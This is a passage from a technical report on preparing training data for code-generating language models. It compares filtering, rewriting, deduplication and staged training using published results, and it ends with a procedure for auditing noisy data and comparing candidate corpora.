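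Kuang and colleagues also tried all ten pairs of techniques, and no pair consistently beat synthesis alone. The best, synthesis followed by refactoring, was 0.15 points ahead of synthesis alone on APPS and MBPP, which is three extra solutions out of 2,000 on each. On CodeContests it was 2.5 points behind. (The improvements of 62.5% and 12.58% that they report for this pair are relative to the original data.)

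Combining two filters did worse on APPS and MBPP than using either one alone. Cleaning followed by selection scored 8.40% on APPS, slightly below the score with the original data. In 10 of the 12 settings, it also produced code with more signs of poor quality than either filter alone. Kuang and colleagues suspect that filtering twice left too little variety in the data. This is tentative because each result comes from a single run, but it fits the coverage argument.

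### Dropping broken code and rewriting the rest

Code with syntax errors is the easiest flawed code to filter out, because a parser can find it without running anything. When Improta and colleagues removed it from the training data, along with code that had quality flaws, the share of generated functions with syntax errors fell from 7.13% to 6.68%. The difference is statistically significant and amounts to about 2,500 of the 551,641 functions.

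Fine-tuning had a much larger effect than cleaning the data. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 39% of HumanEval, and 15.45% of its functions had syntax errors. Fine-tuning on the uncleaned data more than halved the share with syntax errors and raised the HumanEval score to 51%, compared with 50% for the cleaned data. Rejecting the whole noisy corpus would therefore have lost far more than was gained by filtering it.

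By Improta and colleagues' counts, cleaning the training data reduced maintainability problems in the generated code by about 71% but security problems by only 45%. A developer who filters for security should therefore measure security problems separately, because a drop in the total may come mostly from problems that are easier to reduce.

Rewriting keeps an example's subject while changing its code. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025), Fujii and colleagues remove Python code with syntax errors or a poor style score, then have a language model rewrite the rest as self-contained examples in a uniform style. With training compute held fixed, the rewritten corpus gave consistent gains on code benchmarks. The researchers argue that the performance of models trained on unfiltered corpora levels off early, and that these models would need far more tokens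 to match the results, if they could match them at all.

According to He and colleagues, rewriting took 22% more computation than having a model score the examples, and gave larger gains on HumanEval. It also lowered the MBPP score by about ten points because the rewriting model changed names. MBPP's tests call functions by fixed names, so correct code can fail if its function has a different name. Renaming functions would also cause errors in a real project, where other files call them by their existing names. Fujii and colleagues tested only Python code, and they didn't test the second rewriting step without the first.

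Rewriting a corpus is easier to justify if many teams reuse the result, and a developer can reduce the work by rewriting only the most useful part.

The form of the training pairs sometimes matters more than errors in them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *DataRecipe*, fine-tuned seven models on five small datasets. Fine-tuning on the 374 training pairs from MBPP raised the HumanEval score of a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model from 47.6% to 53.7%. Fine-tuning on a larger set, 2,380 curated pairs from Stack Overflow, lowered the score from 47.6% to 34.2%. The Stack Overflow pairs consist of short snippets, while HumanEval requires complete functions, so the model may have learned to answer in an unsuitable form.

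Kim and colleagues also tried correcting the datasets. Improving the match between descriptions and code had no significant effect overall, and tidying the code automatically had very mixed results. Giving the datasets a consistent design was the only change that helped every model on every benchmark. This suggests checking whether the pairs of descriptions and code resemble the requests and answers expected in use before making detailed corrections.

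### Filters that remove variety

Some common quality filters select for a narrow kind of code. Huang and colleagues, who built OpenCoder, trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on their original data and another only on files from GitHub repositories with at least five stars, a measure of popularity. The model trained on popular repositories scored lower on HumanEval despite its lower training loss, which a developer could easily mistake for an improvement. Huang and colleagues attribute both results to lower diversity, since more uniform code is easier to predict but models learn less from it. They also found plenty of well-structured code among the files that the star filter had removed.

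Removing duplicates did no such harm. The file-by-file method described earlier cut OpenCoder's Python collection from 486 million files to 30 million and still gave better scores than removing only duplicate repositories. Star filtering does more harm because it removes files that have no equivalent elsewhere, while deduplication leaves one copy of each. When choosing between copies, Huang and colleagues kept the file with the most stars and the latest changes.

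They also tried removing duplicates after joining the files and cutting them into chunks of 4,096 tokens. On its own, this method left 325 billion tokens, about ten times as many as the file method, because copies of the same file can start at different places in their chunks. When applied after the file method, it removed only another 0.04 billion tokens. Files are evidently a more useful unit for deduplicating code than repositories or chunks.

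A filter can also remove the data a particular model needs. One of OpenCoder's rules discards files in which more than 40% of the lines contain `assert`, because test files tend to be simple and repetitive. Improta and colleagues excluded every function with "test" in its name. Both choices are reasonable for a model that writes ordinary programs, but they would remove the best examples for a model that writes assertions.

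Strict quality rules can also shift the balance between languages. For *Code2Doc*, Karaman and Akarsu (2025) collected 52,069 functions with documentation from well-known projects and kept 25.6% of them. Java made up 61.4% of the result and C++ only 1.2%, or about 160 examples, mainly because large Java projects document their functions more consistently. Karaman and Akarsu compared their fine-tuned model only with the same model before fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the strict filter helped.

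Comparing a filtered dataset with a random subset of the same size helps show whether the filter's choices matter. Vitale, Mastropaolo and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Optimizing Datasets for Code Summarization*, which tested a filter on training data for models that describe Java methods. The filter scored how well each description matched its method, and its strictest setting kept about half of each of two datasets, leaving 26,258 and 540,170 pairs. Training on these pairs worked about as well as training on the full sets and saved up to 111 hours. A random half did almost as well, so most of the saving did not depend on the quality of the descriptions.

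Vitale and colleagues started from data that an earlier tool had cleaned, and their model had only 220 million parameters. A larger model trained on dirtier data might benefit more from the filter. But without the random subset for comparison, they could easily have credited the filter with finding the useful half of the data.

A filter's effect also depends on how long the model is trained and how it is evaluated. He and colleagues describe an experiment in which removing long files improved scores on short problems when computation was limited. The advantage disappeared with more training, and the model became worse at handling long files. CleanTest improved most results, but on one dataset it made StarCoder's tests about 11% less likely to compile.

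### Broad data first, cleaner data later

A developer can use both a larger corpus and a cleaner one at different stages of training. Training usually starts with broad data and ends with a smaller, cleaner set.

OpenCoder's pretraining finished with 100 billion tokens, during which the size of each update gradually fell. Of these tokens, 84 billion came from the ordinary corpus, 12.4 billion were self-contained algorithmic code selected from that corpus, and 3.6 billion were synthetic code and textbook-style explanations. The synthetic functions had all passed their tests. Leaving out the algorithmic and synthetic data lowered the HumanEval score considerably.

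This order has the advantage of concentrating the best data in the last phase. The 16 billion special tokens made up 16% of that phase, but would have made up only 0.6% of the larger model's 2.5 trillion training tokens if spread evenly. What the model learns from later data is also less likely to be overwritten, so those data probably have more influence on traits such as how it lays out an answer. Random errors in the early data matter less because the model averages over a huge number of examples. Huang and colleagues kept most of the ordinary corpus in the last phase so that the model wouldn't lose abilities it had learned.

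The OpenCoder experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from cleaner data. The algorithmic code consisted of files containing phrases such as `def solution`, and such files resemble HumanEval problems. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on tasks similar to HumanEval's, as with phi-1's exercises.

Fine-tuning gives better evidence on the order. In the two-stage experiment described earlier, training on broad examples and then code examples beat training on either set alone or on a mixture of both. On Arena, which represented real-world requests, adding the broad stage before the code examples raised the score from 5.3 to 6.9. The broad examples alone scored 5.8 and the mixture 3.8. But on HumanEval, the code examples alone did far better than the broad ones alone, so a team that looked only at HumanEval might have dropped the broad data.

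Huang and colleagues didn't test the reverse order or a mixture that gave the code examples more weight. Their sequence beat their mixture, but other schedules might work just as well.

Training on cleaner data at the end doesn't necessarily erase what a model learned before. The model that Improta and colleagues fine-tuned on cleaned functions still produced some flawed ones. If a flaw is serious and common, it is safer to remove it from the data used earlier in training too.

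### A procedure for choosing

The evaluation set should be prepared first, because errors in it distort every later comparison. It is also small enough to check by hand, since 500 tasks at 20 minutes each take about 167 hours. The set should contain the kinds of task users will ask for, in roughly the same proportions, and stay the same throughout. Applying the training filter to the evaluation data would hide how filtering affects the model's performance on the kinds of input the filter rejects.

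The next step is to estimate the noise rate from a random sample of the training pairs. If the true rate is 20%, then 95% of the time a sample of 100 gives an estimate within about eight percentage points, and a sample of 400 within about four. The larger sample is accurate enough to distinguish 20% from a break-even point of 30%. But a task that makes up 1% of the corpus would appear only about four times among 400 pairs, so important rare tasks need separate samples.

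The reviewers should record what is wrong with each pair, where it came from and which rule created it. If 60 of 80 wrong pairs come from a rule that repeatedly selects `size`, correcting the rule will help more than deleting those 60 pairs. They should also count copies, since one wrong file can appear hundreds of times.

A language model can extend the audit, but its labels need checking too. He et al. cite a project on general text that spent $13,858 to have a model label 35,700 documents. People had checked the labelling instructions on only 20 documents, and a smaller model trained on the labels was about 80% accurate.

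Before applying a filter, the developer should compare the share of each kind of task it would remove. If it would remove 10% of a corpus but 60% of its database queries, the developer needs to set a different threshold for queries or correct them instead of removing them. To set their thresholds, Huang and colleagues looked at the files that only one rule removed, and they dropped that rule if the files weren't clearly bad.

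To compare the candidate corpora fairly, the developer should give each model the same amount of computation and train one on a random subset as large as the filtered corpus. If the filtered data do no better than the random subset, the filter isn't selecting anything useful. Detecting small differences also takes several runs and enough test problems. At a score of 50%, the standard error is about four percentage points on HumanEval's 164 problems and about two on 500. The best treatment of the data can change with scale, so the developer should compare at least two model sizes or lengths of training, and check whether the better corpus's lead grows or shrinks.

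If the remaining failures are mostly on kinds of task that are rare or missing in the data, the developer should spend the rest of the budget on collecting new tasks. He et al. report a test of Rust programming in which models solved 56.1% of tasks that used features they could have learned about in training, but only 32.5% of those that used newer features. Correcting old examples can't teach a model about features that didn't exist when those examples were written.

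If the model fails on common tasks and repeats mistakes found in the audit, correcting those mistakes is more useful than adding data, starting with the source of the most frequent error. In reinforcement learning, that usually means improving the tests. If the errors are scattered and the task is already common in the data, adding more examples of the same kind may be the easiest remedy.
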